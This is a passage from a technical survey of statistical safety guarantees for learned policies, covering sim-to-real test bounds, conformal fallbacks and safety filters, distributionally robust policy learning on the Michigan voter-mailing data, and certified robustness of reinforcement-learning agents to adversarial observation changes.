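Vincent and colleagues suggest choosing η from past experience or estimating it by comparing the distributions of simulated and real rewards. Even if the simulator is perfect, showing with 95% confidence that η is at most 0.03 at every threshold takes about 1,660 real runs by the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. With 59 real runs, the same inequality can't bound η below about 0.16, but applying the order-statistic bound directly to those runs would certify the real 5% quantile without a simulator.

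The gap between simulation and reality depends on the policy, since a faster policy may reach states where the simulator is less accurate. An estimate of the gap for one policy may therefore be wrong for another, so reuse across many policies may not justify the effort of estimating it.

Some researchers use simulation to reduce the number of hardware runs rather than eliminate them. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines many simulated runs with a few real ones to bound a policy's mean performance. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) describes one such protocol. The evaluator draws a random set of physical set-ups, recreates all of them in simulation, and also runs a random few on hardware. If the simulated success rate is 80%, and real runs succeed 6 percentage points less often than the matching simulated runs, the estimated real success rate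 is 74%.

The paired runs correct any consistent bias in the simulator. The saving in hardware runs depends on how well the simulator predicts individual results. If the real success rate is 75%, a single real result has a variance of about 0.19. If simulated and real results differ on 10% of set-ups, their difference has a variance of about 0.1, so the evaluator needs roughly half as many hardware runs. If they differ on 20%, there is no saving. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* reports a 20–25% reduction in hardware effort.

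Another approach is to measure the simulator's error one step at a time. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, train a neural network to bound the difference between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator, with a guarantee that covers states outside the training data. The detailed simulator stands in for reality, so the bound doesn't account for that simulator's own error. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) covers simulators with random noise and bounds how far the average simulated next state is from the real one. This bound relies on a Lipschitz constant, which limits how quickly the system's response can change between nearby states. An engineer would still have to work out how an error in the next state changes the failure probability of a whole run.

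In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, Han and Feng (2026) have the robot identify its real environment from a few observed transitions and adjust its caution to the accuracy of that estimate. However, their safety limit is on expected cost.

### Optimizing on the test runs

The 59-run bound, like the split-sample tests on old records, requires a policy finished before the test. The scenario approach, developed by Calafiore, Campi and Garatti, gives a guarantee for some solutions optimized on the samples themselves.

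Suppose a controller has d adjustable numbers, and the engineer picks the best values that keep all N sampled scenarios safe. If the problem is convex, at most d of the scenarios determine the solution, and removing any of the others would leave it unchanged. Campi and Garatti (2008) showed that the chance that the solution fails more than a fraction α of the time is at most the probability of fewer than d failures in N trials that each fail with probability α.

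With d = 1 this is (1−α)ᴺ, the same as the worst-run bound, which also comes from optimizing one number, the highest reward threshold that every run meets. For α = 5% and 95% confidence, one adjustable number requires 59 scenarios, two require 93, ten require about 310, and 1,000 require about 21,000. Neural networks often have far more weights than that, and training them is not a convex problem, so practitioners usually train first and then test on fresh runs.

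### Carrying a bound to a modified policy

Changing a policy after testing it would normally mean testing it again. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) bounds the new policy's failure probability before that policy has run. The binomial calculation above first certifies that a base policy's failure probability is at most ε. In any state, the new policy may be at most c times as likely as the base policy to take any given action. A run of T steps is then at most cᵀ times as likely under the new policy as under the base policy, so by the density-ratio rule the new policy's failure probability is at most ε × cᵀ.

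To enforce the limit, the method replaces the new policy's action distribution at each step with the closest permitted one. For normal distributions, finding it means solving a small convex problem, which takes milliseconds. The permitted distribution always has a smaller spread than the base policy's, so if the base policy hardly varies its actions, the new policy can't differ much from it.

Cloete and colleagues tested a simulated robot that had to reach a goal in time without touching a hazard. About 10,000 runs of the base policy gave ε = 0.9% at very high confidence. Because the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps T, they had the robot choose actions a tenth as often as usual and limited runs to 21 steps. With c = 1.12, the guaranteed bound was 10%, and successful runs were about 2% shorter on average. Raising c to 1.25 brought the bound close to 100%.

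The measured results were much better. Bounds computed afterwards from 1,000 runs of each modified policy stayed at about 2.5% over this range. For a policy trained under the limit, the bound was still about 2.5% at c = 100, where successful runs were 14% shorter. A policy trained to reach the goal quickly without accounting for the hazard, and constrained only afterwards, failed much more often at c = 100. Cloete and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is very conservative.

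An engineer with a good simulator would learn more from testing the new policy in it than from the advance bound. The bound is useful when there is no good simulator and the policy has to learn on the real machine, provided that a 2% improvement justifies a tenfold rise in the guaranteed limit.

### Switching to a fallback

A robot can also check for problems while it operates. In *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (Huang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), a simulated car uses a fast driving policy until its predictions become unreliable, then switches to a cautious one.

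A neural network predicts how close the nearest vehicle will be three steps later, on a scale where higher values mean closer. The method adds a margin to this prediction and adjusts the margin after each outcome. With a target error rate of 10%, the margin rises by 0.9 units if the true value exceeded the prediction plus the margin, and falls by 0.1 units otherwise. These changes balance when the true value exceeds this sum 10% of the time. If the road becomes less predictable, the margin grows. The car drives cautiously whenever the sum passes a fixed threshold.

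Huang and colleagues compared this switch with a policy that received the prediction and margin as inputs and learned how to use them. They trained all the policies at speeds of 20–30 meters per second, then tested them both in that range and with higher speeds allowed. The table shows how many seconds the car drove on average before a collision, up to 40.

| Policy | 20–30 m/s | 20–40 m/s | 20–50 m/s |
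|---|---|---|---|
| Fast policy alone | 33.6 | 19.4 | 13.3 |
| Learned use of the prediction only | 32.7 | 19.4 | 20.3 |
| Learned use of prediction and margin | 32.2 | 25.0 | 20.1 |
| Simple switch | 38.7 | 37.8 | 34.9 |

The simple switch did best in all three tests, with a large lead at the higher speeds. Huang and colleagues suggest that the learning policy saw only small margins in training and so never learned what to do when the margin was large. The switch has the right response built in. Adding penalties for large margins to the training objective did not close the gap.

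Part of its advantage comes from driving more slowly, at about 25 meters per second in the last test versus 36 for the fast policy. But multiplying average speed by average duration suggests it also covered nearly twice the distance. On a real four-legged robot, a similar rule reduced speed when the camera was likely to lose track of the robot's position. The robot followed its path more accurately and usually took slightly longer, though each comparison used only three repetitions.

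The guarantee is that the long-run rate of prediction errors approaches 10%, whatever happens on the road. It doesn't limit collisions, which could all occur during the 10% of predictions that are wrong. It is also weak over short periods. With the step size that Huang and colleagues used, the bound on the error rate over W predictions is 10% plus about 11/W, or about 21% for 100 predictions. When the policy's actions affect the outcomes, the guarantee also requires a fallback that eventually makes the predictions reliable again.

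### Updating the safety margin and the policy together

Control engineers often add a safety filter to a robot's controller. The filter uses a model of the robot to change each action as little as needed to keep the robot safe, even if the model is off by as much as r. Conformal prediction can estimate r from the model's errors on past runs. But changing r changes the robot's actions, which take it to different states where the model may be less accurate.

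*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2026) gives an example in which adding a filter makes a safe system unsafe. The robot is safe as long as its position x is not negative. A negative control signal increases x, but the model predicts that it decreases x. The engineer measures the model's errors under a constant negative signal, and every run is safe. A filter whose margin is based on those errors then applies a positive signal, which the model predicts will increase x. The signal actually decreases x and drives the robot out of the safe region on every run.

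Their solution is to update the policy in rounds and budget for the shift that each update causes. Let q be the high quantile of model error measured under the current policy, and suppose that changing the margin by one unit can raise the error on any run by at most κ. The next margin must then satisfy

r_next ≥ q + κ × |r_next − r|.

If r = 3, q = 2 and κ = 0.3, the smallest permitted margin is 2.23. Setting it to 2 would ignore the change in behavior that a smaller margin causes. With a permitted margin, the next policy stays safe with probability at least 1−α, with confidence 1−δ over the calibration runs.

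Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze with 17 obstacles, where the margin was supposed to cover the model error on at least 90% of runs. Their method covered it on 99.8% of runs, compared with 87.2% for a margin recalibrated each round without the extra allowance and 66.8% for a margin calibrated only once. All three methods kept the robot safe on every run, so the experiment doesn't show that missing the 90% target made the robot less safe.

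Some of the excess coverage comes from the calibration formula. With 200 runs, α = 10% and δ = 5%, it takes the third largest error as q, whereas the binomial calculation would justify the 13th largest. A bigger difficulty is κ, which depends on Lipschitz constants of the unknown real system. The value the formula gives for κ grows exponentially with the length of a run, and the proof that the margins converge requires κ to be below 1/3. Engineers can estimate part of κ from data, but doing so lowers the confidence level of the guarantee.

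The same idea appeared earlier in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025), where the shift comes from other agents that react to the robot. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends the idea to teams of robots and notes that some other methods guarantee only a long-run average or eventual convergence, which leaves individual updates without a guarantee.

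*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reweights the old calibration data to match the new policy, as the conformal methods for treatment choice do. The weights are harder to handle here because each policy depends on data collected under the previous ones. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) builds on that method, aiming to make the weights easier to estimate and to limit risk with high probability instead of only on average.

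## Learning a policy for a population that differs from the data

*Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (Blanchet, Si and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when an organization learns a policy in one population and has to use it in another. It uses data from an experiment before Michigan's August 2006 primary, in which researchers mailed letters to randomly chosen households to see whether social pressure makes people vote. The records cover 180,002 voters in 101 cities. Five-ninths of the voters received no letter, and the rest were split equally among four letters. The mildest letter asked people to do their civic duty. The strongest listed the household's and the neighbors' voting records, and warned that the neighbors would learn who had voted this time.

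A policy that only maximized turnout would probably send everyone the strongest letter, so Blanchet and colleagues subtract a social cost. The reward is 1 if the person votes and 0 otherwise, minus this cost, which rises from 0.30 for no letter to 0.38 for the strongest. These costs are close to the average turnout under each option, so giving everyone the same option earns about zero, and a policy can gain only by matching letters to people. They learn a policy from 100 cities and test it in the one left out. Voters there may differ in age or household size, and people with the same recorded traits may respond differently.

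### The worst population within a radius

Blanchet and colleagues choose the policy π that solves

max over π, min over Q with D(Q‖P) ≤ ρ, of E_Q[R].

Here P is the distribution behind the data, Q is the distribution of a possible new population, R is the reward under π, and ρ is the radius, the largest shift the policy has to withstand. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(q/p) under Q and is zero when Q and P are the same. The ratio q/p is how many times as likely an outcome is under Q as under P.

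The inner problem ranges over infinitely many populations, but it reduces to a search over one positive number, λ:

worst-case mean = max over λ of { −λ ln E_P[exp(−R/λ)] − λρ }.

To see why, multiply the probability of every outcome in the data by exp(−R/λ), which favors low rewards, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Call the result P_λ. The definition of the divergence then gives

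D(Q‖P_λ) = D(Q‖P) + E_Q[R]/λ + ln E_P[exp(−R/λ)].

A divergence is never negative, so the right-hand side is at least zero. Since D(Q‖P) is at most ρ, rearranging shows that E_Q[R] is at least the expression in braces. Every λ therefore gives a valid lower bound. The bound is exact when P_λ lies at distance ρ from P, because P_λ is then itself the worst population. (If ρ is too large for any λ to achieve this, the worst case is the lowest possible reward.)

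Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time, with reward 1 for success and 0 for failure, and ρ = 0.05. The best λ is about 1.17, which multiplies the weight of each success by 0.43. This raises the failure rate from 10% to 20.7%, so the worst-case success rate is about 79%.

With this scoring, the bound on the mean also bounds the failure probability, and the probability of a rare failure can grow by a much larger factor than that of a common one.

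| Radius ρ | Worst failure rate if 10% in the data | Worst failure rate if 0.1% in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14.5% | 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 20.7% | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 25.7% | 3.7% |
| 0.2 | 33.2% | 6.3% |
| 0.4 | 44.7% | 10.7% |

At ρ = 0.05, a policy must fail at most 0.8% of the time in the data to guarantee a failure rate of at most 5% after the shift.

Blanchet and colleagues estimate the worst case from records by replacing E_P[exp(−R/λ)] with an importance-weighted average. They then alternate between finding the best policy for the current λ and the best λ for the current policy, a procedure that may stop at a local optimum. The method requires overlap, known probabilities for the recorded actions, and records of everything that influenced both the action and the outcome (no unmeasured confounding), all of which the random mailing satisfies.

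The robust policy tends to avoid actions with variable rewards. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, it picks the action with the highest value of mean − σ²/(2λ). With λ = 1, it picks an action with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.2 over one with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.8.

Blanchet and colleagues prove that the learned policy's worst-case reward falls short of the best achievable by an amount of order 1/√n, and that no method can improve on this rate. The constants are large, however. Even if every voter had at least a 30% chance of voting and at least a 30% chance of staying home under every option, the bound for the small decision trees in the voting study would apply only with roughly six billion voters. The bound therefore gives no usable number for Michigan, though it supports the method in principle.

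### CVaR as a worst case

CVaR at level α is also a worst-case mean, but it limits the density ratio w = q/p to at most 1/α instead of limiting the divergence. The new mean is E_P[wR], and w must average 1 under P for the new probabilities to add up to 1. The mean is lowest when the worst outcomes get the largest permitted weight, 1/α, and the rest get zero. Since w averages 1, the outcomes with weight 1/α make up a fraction α of the data. (An outcome that straddles the cutoff gets part of the weight.) The worst-case mean is therefore the average over the worst fraction α, which is the CVaR.

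With 100 recorded outcomes and α = 25%, the worst-case reweighting gives the 25 worst outcomes four times their original weight and the other 75 no weight. Maximizing the average of the worst quarter of outcomes in the present population therefore leads to the same policy as maximizing the worst-case average over new populations in which any outcome could be up to four times as common. The CVaR at 25% is also a lower bound on the average reward in any subgroup that makes up at least a quarter of the population, because restricting to such a subgroup raises no outcome's probability by more than a factor of four.

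A divergence limit, like a total variation limit, protects less against rare failures than a density ratio limit does. A failure rate of 0.1% can rise to at most 0.4% if the density ratio is at most 4, but to 2.3% if the divergence is at most 0.05.

### Results in the held-out cities

Blanchet and colleagues left out each of the 101 cities in turn, learned small decision trees from the other 100, and estimated the average reward in the omitted city by importance weighting. The table shows how the policies performed in the weaker cities.

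| Policy | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | 20th percentile | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.110 | −0.069 | −0.036 | 0.099 |
| Robust, ρ = 0.1 | −0.101 | −0.049 | −0.022 | 0.099 |
| Robust, ρ = 0.2 | −0.079 | −0.052 | −0.022 | 0.090 |
| Robust, ρ = 0.3 | −0.068 | −0.041 | −0.019 | 0.086 |
| Robust, ρ = 0.4 | −0.068 | −0.043 | −0.020 | 0.086 |

Blanchet and colleagues describe the average scores as comparable, so the robust policies improved the weak cities' scores with little loss elsewhere. But some of the improvement may come from measurement noise. A voter who received a particular letter has weight 9, while one who received nothing has weight 1.8, so estimates are noisier for policies that send more letters. In a city with 500 voters, the standard error is about 0.065 for a policy that sends everyone the strongest letter and about 0.027 for one that sends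 nothing. An example tree they show for ρ = 0.4 sends nothing to almost everyone, so its scores would vary less than the ordinary policy's even if all the cities were identical.

### Different people or different responses

The divergence limit above covers changes in the mix of people (covariate shift) and changes in how they respond (concept drift) together. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts* treats them separately because an organization can often observe the characteristics of the new population before it acts. It can then reweight the records to match the new mix, and needs worst-case protection only against changes in responses, which it can't yet see.

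Suppose half of all patients always recover under a policy and the other half recover 80% of the time, for an overall rate of 90%. With a joint radius of 0.05, the worst-case rate is 79%, as before. If instead the mix of patients stays fixed and each group's responses can shift by up to 0.05, the worst-case rate is 83%. The first group stays at 100%, because the data contain no failures in that group and allowing any would make the divergence infinite. The second group falls to 66.5%. The joint limit gives a lower overall rate because it also allows the second group to become more common. If every patient had the same 90% chance of recovery, both limits would give 79%.

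This refinement makes estimation harder because the best λ depends on a person's characteristics. The method estimates a separate function for each action and combines these functions with models of the outcome and of the behaviour policy. It is "doubly robust" because its error depends on the product of the errors in these two models, so one can be fairly inaccurate if the other is accurate. The action probabilities don't have to be known, but the method still requires overlap and no unmeasured confounding. With enough data, the shortfall again shrinks as 1/√n.

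In a simulation with 7,500 records and a radius of 0.1, the new method's policy had a worst-case average reward of 0.158, compared with 0.055 for a version of Blanchet's method. Worst-case average reward is the criterion that the new method optimizes. When the shifts went in random directions, the lowest average reward across 100 test sets was 0.208 for the new method and 0.188 for the version of Blanchet's method, a much smaller difference.

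*Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (Mandal, 2026) covers the opposite case, in which the mix of people changes but the treatment's effect on each kind of person doesn't. It proves the 1/√n rate for limits based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the χ² divergence and CVaR. For the two divergences, a modified algorithm learns faster when few people have a treatment effect close to zero. In an intermediate case, the shortfall shrinks as n^(−2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, so a hundred times as many records cut it by a factor of about 22, compared with 10 at the usual rate.

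The faster rate also assumes that the available policies include the ideal rule, which treats exactly those people whom treatment helps on average. But if effects don't change, that rule is best for every mix of people, so the robust target is the same as the ordinary one. The two targets can differ only when the available policies are too simple to include the ideal rule, as when a welfare agency must treat everyone in a county or no one. The best choice then depends on the mix, but the faster rate no longer applies.

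Mandal also ran an experiment based on California's GAIN welfare-to-work program, using partly simulated data and deliberately choosing different counties for training and testing. He reports meaningful improvements over ordinary policy learning under this shift and competitive results without it.

### Declining to choose

Allowing a policy to decline to choose a treatment can also protect it against a change in outcomes. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies policies that can treat, not treat or abstain. Abstaining could mean referring the case to an expert, and the paper models it as giving a reward equal to the average of the two outcomes plus a small bonus.

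They show that this bonus is equivalent to protection against a particular shift. Suppose outcomes may shift by a total of up to s, measured by the Wasserstein distance (the average amount by which outcomes have to move to turn one distribution into the other). If the policy always chooses one treatment, the whole shift can fall on that treatment and lower the average reward by s. If the policy flips a fair coin between the two treatments, the same shift can lower the average reward by only s/2, because each treatment is used half the time. Maximizing the worst-case reward is therefore the same as maximizing the reward with an abstention bonus of s/2.

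Suppose s is 10 percentage points. If treatment succeeds 62% of the time and no treatment 58%, committing to treatment guarantees a 52% success rate, while a coin flip guarantees 60 − 5 = 55%. If the success rates are 75% and 55%, committing guarantees 65% and the coin flip only 60%. The policy should commit only when the two success rates differ by more than s. This calculation limits the shift separately for each kind of patient. If the limit applied only to the average over all patients, the whole shift could fall on those for whom the policy commits, and flipping a coin for the others would give less protection.

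Sawarni and colleagues' algorithm finds a set of policies that look nearly optimal and abstains where those policies differ. It requires overlap and no unmeasured confounding. The simulations test whether it can safely improve on an existing policy, so they don't show how well it handles a real change in outcomes.

### A quantile over environments

All these methods protect against the worst member of a set. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, argue that worst-case methods tend to be too conservative because their worst cases are unlikely in practice. They assume that the training environments and future ones come from the same distribution. In the terms used here, they look for the policy and the largest t such that

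P( average reward in a new environment ≥ t ) ≥ 1−α.

The method was developed for predictors, with average loss in place of reward. In one example, the task is to identify animals in photographs, and each environment is a different camera. In medicine, the environments might be hospitals. No one has to specify a radius, because the differences among the training environments show how much a new one is likely to differ.

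The practical algorithm, Empirical Quantile Risk Minimization, calculates a predictor's loss in each training environment, fits a smooth curve to the distribution of these losses, and minimizes an upper quantile of the fitted distribution. The curve extends beyond the largest observed loss, so the estimate allows for environments worse than any in the data. How far it extends depends on the smoothing rule, so choosing that rule amounts to making an assumption about the tail. Eastwood and colleagues report that the algorithm outperforms leading alternatives on several standard tests of performance in new environments, including datasets from WILDS and DomainBed. They also argue that results on such tests should include quantiles across environments as well as averages.

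Under their theorem, the estimated quantile approaches the true one only as both the number of environments and the number of cases in each grow. More cases make the measurement of each environment more precise but don't show how much environments vary. With ten training hospitals, there is a 60% chance that none belongs to the worst 5%. The earlier 59-run calculation also applies to environments, so the 101 Michigan cities would be enough for a 95%-confidence bound on the 5% quantile for a fixed policy, if their average rewards were known exactly. Two large cities would be too few, even with 90,000 voters in each.

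Because the guarantee concerns averages, a policy can meet it and still do badly for many voters in each city. The guarantee also assumes that new elections come from the distribution that produced Michigan's cities in 2006, which is not true of an election in another state or decade. The worst-case method doesn't need this assumption, but it does need a radius.

### Choosing the radius

One of the two ways Blanchet and colleagues propose to set ρ is to measure past shifts. They randomly split the training cities into groups of 20% and 80%, 100 times, and estimated the divergence between the two groups each time. They calculated this divergence as the sum of a term for differences in the mix of voters and a term for differences in turnout among similar voters. The total was below 0.2 in about 90% of the splits.

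This estimate may be too low for a single city. Pooling about 20 cities averages out many of their differences, and a pooled group never diverges more from a reference population than its members do on average. A radius chosen from pooled cities could therefore fail to cover many individual cities.

The other proposal chooses the radius by how much reward the decision-maker is willing to give up for robustness. The decision-maker calculates the best worst-case reward at each radius and picks the largest radius at which the drop from the ordinary optimum stays within a set limit. If the guaranteed success rate falls from 90% at ρ = 0 to 79% at ρ = 0.05, a limit of 11 points gives a radius of 0.05. If the population doesn't change, the actual loss is smaller, because the robust policy does better in the original population than in its worst case. But the limit reflects only what the decision-maker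 is willing to give up, and the new population may require a larger radius. Blanchet and colleagues themselves call the choice more a managerial decision than a scientific procedure.

If ρ is too small, the new population can lie outside the set, and the guarantee no longer applies. If ρ is too large, the policy gives up reward to guard against shifts that won't happen. In one simulation, the exact value of ρ mattered little. A policy trained with ρ = 0.2 had a higher worst-case reward than the ordinary policy at every test radius from 0.02 to 0.4. The gains were small: 0.216 against 0.214 at the smallest radius, and 0.065 against 0.060 at the largest.

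The voting data illustrate why critics find the worst cases implausible. Suppose turnout is 30% without a letter and 38% with the strongest one. With a divergence of 0.2, these rates can fall to about 5% and 10%, and with 0.4 they can fall to zero and about 2%. Since almost nobody votes in that last case, the options differ mainly in cost, and the cheapest is to send nothing. This would explain why the example tree for ρ = 0.4 assigns so few letters. In the held-out cities, the policies trained at that radius had a 5th-percentile score of −0.068. For a policy that sends nothing, that score corresponds to turnout of about 23%.

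A radius of 0.2 can produce an absurd worst case even if it is a fair estimate of how much cities differ. The estimate includes every difference between the groups of cities, even differences in age and household size that may hardly affect turnout. The worst-case calculation then uses the whole amount to lower turnout. Setting separate limits on changes in the mix of people and changes in their responses reduces this problem, but even a limit on responses alone allows everyone to become less willing to vote at the same time.

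The same set can also leave out ordinary changes. If the new population includes even a few people of a kind that could never have appeared in the data, the divergence is infinite, like the density ratio, and no radius is large enough to include that population. Blanchet and colleagues had to group birth years for this reason before estimating the shift. Coarser groups avoid the problem, but the analyst must then assume that people within each group respond alike.

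## Bounding reward when an attacker alters observations

An attacker who can alter a policy's inputs can turn a rare failure into a constant one. For example, an agent that wins 95% of rounds of the video game Pong may lose every round if an attacker can alter each frame slightly so that the agent misjudges it.

More test runs would only measure the 95% more precisely. The rules for extending a guarantee to a changed distribution don't help either. If the attacker always changes frame x to x + δ, the old and new frames never coincide, so the total variation distance between them is 1 and the density ratio is infinite, however small δ is.

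### Making the distributions overlap

Randomized smoothing solves this by adding independent, normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ to each number in every observation before it reaches the policy. Suppose the observation is the single number 3, and an attacker can change it to 3.5. With σ = 1, the policy receives a draw from a normal distribution centered on 3 without the attack or 3.5 with it, and the two distributions share about 80% of their area. A policy that nearly always does well under the first distribution must therefore do well most of the time under the second.

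The designer runs the noisy policy many times without an attacker and records the returns. Let p be the probability that the return exceeds some level J. Suppose the attacker's changes over a whole run have a total Euclidean size of at most ε, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The return under attack then exceeds J with probability at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function.

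To derive this bound, take a single observed number and let z be the noise plus any change by the attacker. The mean of z is zero without an attack and ε under the largest attack. The density of z under this attack, divided by its density without one, is exp((εz − ε²/2)/σ²), which rises with z. The lowest values of z therefore lose the largest share of their probability, so in the worst case the policy succeeds only when z is below a cutoff. If the policy succeeds with probability p without an attack, this cutoff is σΦ⁻¹(p). Under attack, z falls below it with probability Φ((σΦ⁻¹(p) − ε)/σ), which is the bound. The same calculation applies to a whole run with many noisy numbers, because normal noise spreads equally in every direction and only the noise along the direction of the attacker's change matters.

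For p = 0.95 and ε/σ = 0.5, Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ = 1.645 − 0.5 = 1.145. Φ(1.145) is about 0.874, so the failure probability can rise from 5% to at most 12.6%. The total variation rule gives a limit of 24.7% because it uses only the overlap between the curves, not their shape.

| Attack size ε/σ | Worst failure rate if 5% under noise alone | Worst failure rate if 0.1% under noise alone | Failure rate needed under noise to stay within 5% |
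|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.6% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 26% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 64% | 13.8% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 91% | 46% | 0.0002% |

The first row means that the 5% quantile of return under attack is at least the 1.6% quantile under noise alone. By the worst-run rule for robot tests, certifying the 1.6% quantile takes 186 runs, compared with 59 for the 5% quantile.

Often the attacker can change each observation by up to c, so the total Euclidean size of the changes over H steps can reach c√H. If c is 0.05σ, the total can reach 0.5σ after 100 steps, and the guarantee is 0.87 as before. After 400 steps the total can reach σ and the guarantee is 0.74, and after 2,500 steps the guarantee is only about 0.20.

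More noise makes an attack of a given size smaller relative to the noise, but it also makes the policy worse. Suppose the attack size is ε = 0.5, and a policy succeeds 95% of the time with noise level σ = 1 but only 80% of the time with σ = 2. The guaranteed success rate under attack falls from 87% to 72%, even though the attack shrinks from half the noise level to a quarter.

### Attackers who adapt

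The derivation assumes that the attacker chooses every change before the run. A real attacker can watch the agent's moves, which reveal something about the noise in earlier observations, and can save most of the budget for the moments that matter. If the attacker adapts in this way, the noisy observations no longer follow a normal distribution with a shifted mean, so the argument above fails.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the same bound holds. They first show that an attacker gains nothing by acting at random, because some fixed rule for responding to events does at least as much damage. They then work backwards from the end of the run. At each step, they replace the changes still to come with a single earlier change that uses the same remaining budget. This leaves the worst-case probability the same, because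 only the size of a change matters, not its direction. The result is an attacker who uses the whole budget on one number in the first observation, and the original formula applies to that attacker.

An early attack isn't necessarily the most damaging one against a real agent. The theorem covers every environment and policy, and its bound is exact for some of them. Kumar and colleagues construct a one-step game in which the agent earns a reward only if it receives a number below a cutoff, and an attack lowers its success rate exactly to the bound. A better guarantee would therefore need information about the particular task.

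The proof requires fresh noise at every step that the attacker can't know before choosing that step's change. Many agents base each action on several recent frames. Kumar and colleagues assume that the attacker can alter a frame only when it first arrives, not later in the agent's memory.

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) derived the percentile bound for attackers with a separate limit on each observation. The paper acknowledges that its proof doesn't cover an attacker who adapts. But a limit of c per step keeps the total within c√H, so Kumar's theorem extends the bound to adaptive attackers.

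### Certified scores in games

Kumar and colleagues tested their method on two video games, Pong and Freeway, and two control tasks, Cartpole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and Mountain Car (driving a car up a hill). They trained the agents with noise and used 10,000 runs of each to compute lower bounds on the mean return with 95% confidence.

The bound on the mean comes from bounding the probability of exceeding each possible score. In Cartpole, the agent earns one point for every step the pole stays up, for up to 200 steps. Its mean score is therefore the sum of its probabilities of surviving to each step, and the formula gives a lower bound on each probability.

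In Cartpole and a version of Pong that ends after one goal, the smoothed agents' certified means were higher than the scores of ordinary agents under an attack that Kumar and colleagues designed. The smoothed agents did much better under a similar attack than their certificates guaranteed. The team couldn't tell whether the certificates were too conservative or the attack was too weak, since smoothed agents are harder to attack.

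The method failed on a full game of Pong, which ends when one player has scored 21 goals. If an attack half the size of the noise is possible in each round, the combined attack over 21 rounds is about 2.3 times the noise. An outcome with probability 95% under noise alone then has a guaranteed probability of only 26%. An attack in one round of Pong does little harm in the next because the rounds hardly affect each other, but the bound has to allow for games in which one early mistake ruins every later round.

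A policy that ignores its observations is immune to these attacks, and in a game with no randomness, an agent could win with such a policy by memorizing a successful sequence of moves. To rule this out, Kumar and colleagues used versions of the two video games that randomly interfere with the agent's choice of action.

Wu and colleagues compared nine training methods on Pong, Freeway, Cartpole and a highway-driving simulator. They mostly reported the certified median return, using 10,000 noisy runs to compute each certificate. Agents trained against worst-case changes did best, but the best method differed between Pong and Freeway.

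The games also differed in how much noise the agents could tolerate. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a noise level σ between 0.01 and 0.03 suited almost all the agents in Pong. In Freeway, three agents kept their normal scores even with σ = 4, although here they averaged their estimates over 10,000 noisy copies of each frame before acting.

At the Pong noise levels, the median can be certified only against very small attacks. With 10,000 runs and 95% confidence, a test can bound quantiles only down to about 0.03%. The median under attack can then be certified only if the total change is at most 3.43σ. Over 500 frames this is 0.15σ per frame, or 0.0046 at σ = 0.03. Changing a single color value by one of its 255 brightness steps is already a change of 0.0039. A hundred times as many runs would raise the per-frame limit only to about 0.006.

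### Certifying one action at a time

Wu and colleagues also developed a method that avoids the √H factor by checking whether an attack could change the agent's actions at all. At each step, the agent averages its estimated value of every action over many noisy copies of the observation, then takes the action with the highest average. If these averages are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the two highest are v₁ and v₂, no change smaller than

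(σ/2) × [ Φ⁻¹(v₁) − Φ⁻¹(v₂) ]

can alter the choice. With v₁ = 0.8 and v₂ = 0.6, this radius is about 0.29σ. If each change is smaller than the smallest radius along the run, every action stays the same, and so does the return in a deterministic game.

For larger attacks, the method searches every sequence of actions the attacker could cause and uses the lowest return as the bound. This bounds the worst run rather than a quantile, and it covers adaptive attackers. For some agents, the bound matched the return under an actual attack over a wide range of attack sizes.

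However, the search works only for deterministic environments and a given starting state, and in the worst case the computation it needs grows exponentially with the length of the run. Wu and colleagues limited it to 200 steps in the video games and 10 in the other two tasks. The overall confidence also falls with every state at which an attack could change the action. At 95% confidence per state, 14 such states reduce it to 49%.

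### Bounds in 2025 and 2026

Later work has tried to certify more reward under the same kind of attack. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) bounds the mean return directly by optimization, without first bounding the probability of each score. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains policies to withstand larger certified attacks and gives a formula for the largest attack that keeps the mean return above a chosen value. Suppose returns are never negative, and under noise alone the return is at least 100 with probability 95%. The mean stays at 80 or more if the return still reaches 100 with probability at least 80%. The formula certifies this for attacks of total size up to σ × [Φ⁻¹(0.95) − Φ⁻¹(0.80)], or about 0.80σ.

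Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, bound the exponential utility of the return R instead of its mean,

U = (1/β) ln E[exp(βR)],

where β is negative. This measure gives extra weight to low returns, and the weight increases as β becomes more negative. Li and colleagues find its lowest value over a divergence ball that contains every distribution the attacker could produce.

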